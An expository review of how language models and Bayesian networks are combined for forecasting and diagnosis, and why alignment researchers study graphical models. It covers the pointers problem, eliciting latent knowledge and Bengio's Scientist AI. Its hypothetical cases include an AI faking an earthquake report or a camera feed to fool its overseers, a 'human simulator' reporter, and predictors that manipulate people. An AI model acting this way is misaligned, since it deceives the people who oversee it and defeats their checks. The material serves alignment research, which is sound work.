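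Telling a language model to split a question has not reliably improved its forecasts. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 prompts with a control that only asked for a probability, using four language models from 2024 and 100 questions about events in December 2024. It measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25.

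The models' average scores were between 0.21 and 0.23. A prompt to decompose the event had no significant effect on the score, and one that encouraged Bayesian reasoning made it worse by 0.03. The Bayesian prompt also produced the most extreme forecasts, on average 20 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 13 for the control.

In a second study, which added two early reasoning models, a prompt written by expert forecasters made the score worse by 0.023. It instructed the model to think of two or three related statements and give the odds of the event if each were true. It left out how likely those statements were and what the odds would be if they were false, and a model needs both to work out the probability of the event. This omission may partly explain the poor results.

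Another problem with asking about related events separately is that the answers may be inconsistent. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measured this inconsistency in language models' probabilities for stock returns as the profit a gambler could guarantee by betting against them. It found substantial inconsistency, which increased when the events had richer logical relationships.

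Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, found a way to use such conflicts. For each question, a language model wrote related ones, such as the opposite outcome, a full set of alternatives, and stronger or weaker versions of the same event. GPT-5.1, with access to news searches, forecast each of them separately. A smaller model, which they had trained on past questions, then read all the forecasts and the reasoning behind them and revised the numbers together:

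| Method | Change in Brier score from the original forecasts |
|---|---|
| Trained model with access to the reasoning | 9.3% better |
| Average of ten forecasts of the original question | 6.6% better |
| Mathematical adjustment to make the forecasts consistent | 2.8% better |
| Trained model without access to the reasoning | 2.7% better |
| Untrained model | 4.0% worse |

The untrained model made the forecasts perfectly consistent but less accurate. Consistency rules out some sets of numbers, but the reasoning helps show which number is wrong. Asking the original question ten times also gave much of the improvement, so part of the advantage of splitting questions may come from making more attempts.

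### Language models that fill in a network

A language model can also supply the parts of a Bayesian network and leave the calculation to ordinary software. *BIRD* (2024) reported that such a network estimated probabilities 30% better than the language model did when asked for them directly. *ANCHOR* (Qiu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) developed the method further. A language model lists factors that could affect a decision, picks out those that apply to the case, and estimates how strongly each one supports either outcome. The software puts these estimates into two networks. One, known as naive Bayes, treats the factors as conditionally independent given the outcome. The other adds hidden variables. The final answer is a weighted average of the two networks' results.

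In the main test, the system saw two conditions that both supported the same outcome and had to judge which gave more support, or whether they were equal. The scores work much like the share of correct answers:

| Method, using the same language model | Score |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.333 |
| Asking for a probability under each condition | 0.470 |
| Asking which condition gives more support | 0.534 |
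| ANCHOR | 0.606 |

Nearly half of the improvement over asking for probabilities therefore came from asking a more suitable question, without any network. Removing the network of hidden variables lowered the score by 0.090 with the larger of two language models, but by only 0.014 with the smaller one.

The division of labour is clearer in *MoBayes* (Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for medical diagnosis. A language model talks to the patient and turns the answers into a list of findings. A separate program tracks the probability of each disease, chooses the question likely to be most informative, and gives a diagnosis only if one disease becomes probable enough. On 50 simulated patients, GPT-5.4 alone identified the right disease 60% of the time, while the much cheaper GPT-5.4-nano did so 78% of the time with the program.

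But the program's tables came from about a million records in the same collection as the test patients, and GPT-5.4 had no access to those records. Kesmen and colleagues therefore ran a comparison in which a leading language model supplied all the probabilities. A cheap model with the program then matched the leading model's accuracy on the cases where each gave a diagnosis, at about a tenth of the cost per token. This suggests that better information accounted for much of the original accuracy advantage. The lower cost still matters for a bounded agent, which can work out its tables once and reuse them for every patient.

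A further test used cases based on American medical exams, with GPT-5.4-nano supplying the tables. The program was right on 76% of 50 cases, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4 alone. But it was right on only 70% of 100 cases, while one version of a rival system with no such program reached 80%. Unlike a language model that reads the whole conversation, the program can consider only the diseases in its tables, and it ignores anything a patient mentions that doesn't answer the current question.

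The numbers in these tables are often rough. Nafar and Venable (2025), in *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*, had language models fill in the tables of 80 published networks, and the models' numbers were better than random or uniform ones. In *ProbMedTOD* (2026), a medical dialogue system, the network's probabilities linking diseases to symptoms had an average relative entropy of 0.38 from those calculated from data. Numbers drawn at random from a bell curve fitted to the data were almost as close, at 0.41. The network still ranked diseases better than chance, so a network can be useful for diagnosis even when its individual probabilities have considerable errors.

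Mistakes about how the parts are connected can do more damage. *CHAIN* (2026) describes a system that collects causal stories leading to an event and combines them with a noisy-OR. In one example, the language model alone gave a probability of 0.35, while the noisy-OR of 39 stories gave 0.99999. A noisy-OR treats the stories as independent, so it would reach that figure if each had a probability of only 0.26. But 39 stories about one event are likely to share many causes, so the system was probably counting the same evidence repeatedly. It blended the 0.99999 with a more cautious estimate to reach 0.84. The event happened, but one outcome can't show that 0.84 was a reasonable forecast.

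Building a graph of causes may help more with finding evidence than with calculating probabilities. In *WorldReasoner* (2026), a test with 345 forecasting questions, language models that built such a graph identified more of the key events. Access to relevant news had the largest effect on accuracy, and the models still had trouble turning good evidence into well-calibrated probabilities.

### Workers who see only one piece

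In an experiment it described in 2020, Ought tested its own kind of factored cognition, which divides a question among many workers. Together, the participants judged short arguments for claims about film reviews. Each participant saw only one step of an argument, without the review, and judged whether that step was valid.

The participants caught some false claims by spotting an implausible step. But they often disagreed about whether a step was valid, and Ought concluded that the method was brittle even for arguments with only a few steps. The consultant had the same problem. If people wrongly reject one sound step in ten, and an argument needs all five of its steps to pass, 41% of sound arguments will fail. Having several people check each step would reduce this figure, but only if they didn't all make the same mistakes.

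Ought later split tasks across calls to a language model. In 2023, Justin Reppert and colleagues at Ought described a method in which a person finds where a divided task goes wrong, then splits that part further or improves its instructions. On questions about the placebos used in clinical trials, the method reached 65% accuracy, compared with 25% for a method that divided the task less. Some of this gain may have come from the person's repeated corrections rather than from the division.

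These experiments show that dividing a task can help and that mistakes in the parts can make the final answer wrong, but they provide little evidence about whether Bayesian updating can be local. Ought's participants passed on verdicts and written answers, and had no rule for combining probabilities or avoiding double counting. To test Pearl's method on a group of people, researchers would have to give each person one variable and its probability table, and have people with linked variables exchange his two kinds of message.

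## Why alignment researchers study graphical models

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people actually want. Researchers in the field study graphical models for several different reasons, some of which would still apply even if neither people nor trained networks had factored beliefs.

### Wanting things that nobody observes

Suppose the owner of the burglar alarm asks an AI system to keep burglars out of the house. The homeowner can't observe burglaries directly, so burglary is a latent variable in their model. After both neighbours call, the homeowner gives burglary a probability of 28.4%. If the designers trained the system to minimise this probability, it could broadcast a false report of an earthquake, which would lower the probability to 0.33% even if a burglar were in the house.

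Most human values are like this, Wentworth argues in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). What people want, such as a friend's happiness, depends on latent variables in their models of the world. If *z* stands for the values of those variables and *u*(z) for how good they are, an ideal agent picks the action with the highest expected utility:

expected utility = sum over z of P(z | observations, action) × u(z)

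The probabilities come from the agent's own model, so this is only an estimate of *u*(z). A helpful AI system should raise *u*(z) itself, but the agent may never learn its value. In Wentworth's example, someone pays to have their name etched on a plaque aboard a departing spacecraft. They would mind if the engineers left it off, but they would never find out.

The true value of *u*(z) is also hard to determine, because *z* is defined only within the agent's model. For example, someone may want the ghosts of their ancestors to be happy. An AI system with a more accurate model has no variable for ghosts, so it can't apply the person's values without adopting their model, which would make it predict the world badly. Wentworth's pointers problem is to find out what in the world, if anything, an agent's latent variables correspond to. In 2020, Wentworth considered it the main conceptual barrier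 to alignment.

Watching how people behave isn't enough to work out what they value. Their choices also depend on their estimates, including mistaken ones, and don't show how much they value things they can't affect, such as the happiness of strangers they will never meet.

A reviewer of Wentworth's essay objects that people learn, so they don't have one fixed model. The reviewer suggests defining a person's values on a basic model that is loose enough to fit many theories of the world. Each theory then comes with a rule that translates its states into those of the basic model. For example, someone can care about happiness while remaining open to many theories of psychology, as long as each theory comes with a rule for which mental states count as happy. People can then change their minds about a great deal, but they can never revise the basic model, so it has to be loose enough to fit the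 real world.

Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, uses depression as a more realistic example than ghosts. Many psychologists think depression is a set of problems that reinforce one another, with no single hidden condition behind them. An AI system might model all these problems accurately without a variable for depression. It could try to translate a patient's concept of depression into its own terms, but Demski points out there may be no good translation.

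Demski would instead have the system use models that, by the patient's own standards, track the truth about depression. A patient may already trust an excellent psychiatrist's judgement of how depressed they are more than their own. Similarly, the patient needs reason to think that the system's estimates track the truth. If the designers only required the estimates to agree with the patient's, the system could meet the requirement by fooling the patient, as with the false earthquake.

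Some latent variables seem to correspond to things in the world. Wentworth expects that even an alien would notice the pattern people call "tree", because examining one tree helps predict others. Theorems on natural latents give conditions under which one agent's latent variable can be recovered from another's.

### A test case with two networks

Bayesian networks also have a use that doesn't require anyone to think with them. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A component called the predictor forecasts what the security camera will show after any sequence of actions. The system then carries out the sequence whose predicted video people rate highest. A sequence that feeds the camera a fake picture of the diamond would get a high rating even if a thief had taken the real diamond.

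The predictor can predict that video correctly only if it takes the fake picture into account. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train a second part, the reporter, which would use the predictor's information to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room.

They look for ways that a training method could fail by describing possible cases in detail. In their main case, the predictor and the people who train the reporter both reason by inference in Bayesian networks, but the two networks differ. The predictor's network might have a node for every point in space, recording what is there, while the people's network has a single node for the location of the diamond. Training could then produce either of two reporters:

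- The direct translator works out the values of the people's nodes from the predictor's nodes. To locate the diamond, it checks which points contain it.
- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the actions and the predicted video.

If people label every training example correctly, both reporters give the same answers in training. Their answers differ later, when the system finds a way of tampering that people can't detect. Mistakes in the labels would lead training to favour the human simulator, because it would reproduce them and so fit the data better.

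Favouring simpler reporters may not rule out the human simulator. It has to contain a model of human reasoning, but a direct translator might be even more complicated if the predictor's network is very large and its concepts are unfamiliar. Favouring faster reporters can fail for a similar reason. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a call for new methods by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a possible case in which each of the people's nodes depends on a large share of the predictor's network. Translating could then take far more computation than simulating a person. ARC offered between $5,000 and $50,000 for a method that could handle all the cases it had described.

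Christiano and colleagues want a training method that works even in the worst case, so one possible failure, however unlikely, is enough to reject a method. They therefore consider a predictor that reasons by inference in one big Bayesian network, though they agree that a real one would be messier, mixing heuristics, deduction and other methods. In discussion of the report, the same reply came up to the objection that people don't reason this way either. The reply was that beings who did are neither logically nor physically impossible, and a method meant for the worst case should protect their values too.

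This justifies rejecting a method that fails on Bayesian networks, but it doesn't justify trusting one that succeeds, because messier minds could be harder to handle. ARC accepts this limit and calls the Bayesian network "just one test case". If a method passed, the researchers would look for another case where it fails. They have also considered reasoners that deduce conclusions from a set of premises.

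The exercise's practical value still depends on the models somewhat resembling real systems. If real predictors worked quite differently, researchers might discard a method that would have been safe on every system anyone built. Christiano and colleagues think a realistic predictor would probably use something like inference in Bayesian networks, alongside other strategies.

### Whether explicit parts are easier to inspect

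Some researchers hope that a system made of explicit variables and links would be easier to check than a neural network. Wentworth disputes this in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022), arguing that diagrams like Pearl's seem clear largely because of their labels.

A computer program would handle the pavement example the same way if its variables were named V1, V2 and V3. Someone inspecting it would then see a chain with the numbers 0.2, 0.9, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.01, and could not tell that it was about the weather. The same chain might describe an infection, a fever and a missed day at work. To interpret it, the inspector would have to work out what each variable corresponds to in the world, which is also the difficulty with a neuron. A label helps only if somebody checks it, since a node called "tree" might also respond to lamp posts. Wentworth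 suggests it may even be lucky that neural networks are ahead, because nobody looks at one and wrongly assumes they understand it.

Defenders of explicit models reply that structure limits what a system can do, even if its parts have no labels. A system built on a Bayesian network uses a known inference algorithm to reach its conclusions, whereas a neural network could be carrying out almost any calculation. If researchers discovered that a neural network was doing Bayesian inference on some enormous graph, they would regard this as great progress, even if they couldn't interpret the nodes. With a system built on a Bayesian network, they would know from the start that it was doing Bayesian inference. However, this advantage comes from knowing the algorithm. Without an inference algorithm, a Bayesian network is a circuit much like a neural network, and both limit which parts directly affect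 which others.

A model's size also affects how easy it is to understand. A reviewer of Wentworth's essay calls its title too strong, because a model with 5 unlabelled numbers is easier to understand than one with 5,000. But the reviewer expects that a model that matched human intelligence would have billions of unlabelled nodes and links. At that scale, the model wouldn't be understandable just because it needed fewer numbers than a neural network.

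An inspector who understands every table may still be unable to predict what the system will conclude. The networks that encode logic puzzles have very simple tables, but nobody knows a quick way to update beliefs in these networks. Explicit parts therefore make a system's conclusions predictable only if inference in the whole network is also tractable.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, wants to build a system that makes accurate predictions without having goals. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to develop it, under the name Scientist AI. In a talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (2025), Bengio gave the target of its training as:

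P(statement | context, all the training data)

The variables are statements in ordinary language, so people can ask about things that nobody has observed directly. There are too many possible statements to give each one a node and a table, so a neural network estimates the probability of whichever statement someone asks about. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Bengio described Scientist AI as a neural network with some additions, such as written-out reasoning. Scientist AI would thus have explicit variables but need not store an explicit graph of the links between them.

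Much of the text used to train AI systems is false or self-serving. LawZero therefore plans to mark the difference between "X is true" and "someone wrote X". The system learns to explain why people wrote what they did, and a claim's truth is only one possible reason.

For example, suppose the system thinks a new product is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, then reads the company's statement that it is safe. If the company had nothing to gain, it might write this with probability 0.6 if the product were safe and 0.05 if it weren't, so the system should now believe the product is safe with probability 0.92. If the company were desperate for sales, those figures might be 0.95 and 0.90, and the probability that the product is safe would be only 0.51. This is explaining away, because the company's motive is a rival cause of the statement. Scientist AI is supposed to learn when to believe such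 statements, whereas a system that merely imitated text would learn only that companies make them.

Bengio expects that, with enough data and computation, such a system won't be confident of anything false. It might still answer "unknown" to questions it could have settled, so it doesn't fully solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. But it could be enough for a guardrail that blocks an AI agent's actions unless the system is confident that harm is unlikely. Future harm is usually uncertain, so the guardrail would use statements about its probability that are either true or false, such as that it lies between 0.90 and 0.95.

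All this depends on the statements keeping their ordinary meanings. Bengio can't completely rule out that the meanings will drift, and suggests checking whether the system uses words as a normal language model does. A human simulator could pass that check, because it would output whatever people would say. So the pointers problem remains, although using natural language gives the system a lot of evidence about what people mean.

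Training might also accidentally produce a predictor that manipulates people. Bengio argues that such predictors are extremely rare, and illustrates this with the game of Go. If one move in 100 is good, and a player needs 100 good moves to win, random play wins with probability 0.01^100, or 10^−200. Likewise, a predictor would have to bias many answers in a coordinated way to achieve a harmful goal.

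Even if dangerous predictors are a tiny fraction of all possible predictors, training could still find them, just as it finds accurate predictors, which are also rare. Rarity offers protection only if training doesn't push towards the dangerous ones. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes a design meant to prevent that push by never rewarding the system for the real-world consequences of its answers. It also announces a mathematical argument that, under stated conditions, training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous system. One condition is that dangerous predictors are rare, so the argument is only as strong as the case for that assumption.

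*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that the method would fall short in practice and in theory, and that even a successful Scientist AI would lead to the same alignment failures as AI agents. LawZero's argument covers goals that arise inside the predictor, but not the use of the predictor as part of an agent. LawZero plans to handle actions with separate code that people can audit. The system is still in development. LawZero (2026) announced in September that Canada and Germany would provide up to C$300 million for the work, including computing power and a new office in Berlin.

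### Agents that infer people's models

Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024), in *Possible principles for aligned structure learning agents*, propose something closer to Pearl's networks. Their agent would learn a Bayesian network of its world, including the hidden variables, the links and the numbers that describe them. It would prefer networks that make the data more probable, by this measure:

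log P(data) = accuracy − complexity

Accuracy is how well the agent's updated beliefs fit the data. Complexity is the relative entropy between its updated and earlier beliefs, and penalising it keeps the agent from changing its beliefs more than the data require.

The agent would then infer the world models of other agents, including people. Da Costa and colleagues work with active inference, which extends Friston's theory of free energy to action and includes an agent's preferences in its world model. A machine that inferred a person's model would therefore also learn what the person wants. To illustrate, they sketch a mathematical version of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, under which a machine acts cautiously to minimise the suffering of others.

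It may be impossible to infer people's preferences from their behaviour alone. A homeowner who ignores two calls about the alarm may think a burglary unlikely, or may not mind being burgled. Demski cites Stuart Armstrong's argument that many combinations of beliefs, values and irrationality fit the same behaviour. Choosing the simplest combination doesn't help, and could even give a machine the opposite of the person's values. Yet people often judge one another's wishes correctly, presumably because they begin with good assumptions about what others are like. Armstrong proposes giving machines such assumptions too.

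### What each reason requires

The first premise in the case for factorised cognition, that the full joint distribution is too large to store, is a matter of arithmetic. The reasons for studying graphical models differ in how much they need the other four:

| Reason | The world allows a small representation | Updating is cheap | The agent can find good parts | Real minds work this way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
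| Pointers problem | No | No | No | Only that people's models have hidden variables |
| Test case for eliciting knowledge | No | No | No | No |
| Systems that are easier to inspect | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Scientist AI | Enough regularity for a neural network to learn | Approximately | Partly, since language supplies the variables | No |
| Agents that infer people's models | Yes | Approximately | Yes | Yes, for people |

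The pointers problem arises even without factorisation. An agent with unlimited memory that stored its beliefs in one giant table, covering burglaries as well as phone calls, would still care about something it couldn't observe. Factorisation does, however, help explain how people can value things they never think about. Because Wentworth's agent consults only a small part of its model for each decision, it can care about a distant stranger without ever estimating how the stranger is doing.

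Engineers can inspect a network they build themselves without assuming the modelling claim, but to find one inside an existing AI system, they need that system to contain one.

### Trained systems have no declared variables

Developers don't specify the variables that today's most capable AI systems use, because training produces whatever internal structure helps the system perform well. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to build capable systems from networks that people can read. ARC considers the possibility that training finds concepts people couldn't understand with a similar amount of computation, even with AI assistance. If so, a system limited to concepts people understand would make worse predictions, and developers would have a strong incentive to build systems without that limit.

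Scientist AI partly avoids this problem, because a neural network does the predicting and only the questions and answers have to be in human terms. But the network's calculations could then be as hard to inspect as any other neural network's. Its safety would depend much more on how LawZero trains it than on anyone's ability to read its beliefs.

The doubt is a weak objection to the test case, which uses Bayesian networks as a guess about what a trained system might be doing inside. It also doesn't change the human half of the pointers problem, since nobody declared the variables in people's heads either. Training can sometimes produce separate beliefs unprompted, as it did in small transformers, though the researchers knew which beliefs to look for.

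### Calculation is not free

A more basic difficulty is that a standard Bayesian network, like the ideal Bayesian agent, can't represent uncertainty about arithmetic. After both calls, the homeowner may wonder whether the probability of a burglary is above 10% if they haven't calculated it yet. But the rules of probability require them to be certain already that it is, because this follows from numbers they have accepted.

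A bounded agent needs such doubts because it has to guess what a calculation might show to decide whether it is worth the effort. The homeowner could add a node for the result of the sum and fill in its table from experience, as someone might guess what a calculator will display. This could work well in practice, but the new table would conflict with the others, which already imply the answer. The presumption of independence is one attempt to find better rules for these guesses.

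Complexity measures how far an agent's beliefs move. Da Costa and colleagues suggest that it can stand in for the amount of computation inference requires, but two updates with the same complexity can require very different amounts. Suppose one person hears a secret key of 100 binary digits read aloud, while another has to work it out from a message and its encrypted version. Both start with no idea of the key and end up certain of it, so the complexity is 100 bits in each case. But the first person has almost nothing to calculate, while the second might need trillions of years to find the key.

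This matters less for the test case. Christiano and colleagues let readers imagine that the predictor lists every possible world, although they note that approximate inference would be more realistic. When they consider favouring faster reporters, they can count a reporter's steps from outside, so the reporter needs no beliefs about its own calculations.

The pointers problem is harder to address with a standard network. As Demski notes, people lack the processing power to evaluate their own values fully, and it is hard to define what evaluating them better would mean. Someone who asks what they would want after another year of thought is asking about the result of a calculation nobody has done. A standard network can represent their uncertainty about whether a friend is happy, but not about what they would conclude after more reasoning.

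Scientist AI faces the same difficulty with questions that are settled in principle. Arithmetic determines whether a given 1,000-digit number is prime, so the exact Bayesian probability is either 0 or 1. A system that can't finish the calculation should give a figure in between, or answer "unknown", as Bengio intends. That answer departs from the exact Bayesian one that the system's training is meant to approximate, so its designers need another standard for judging whether its uncertainty is reasonable.
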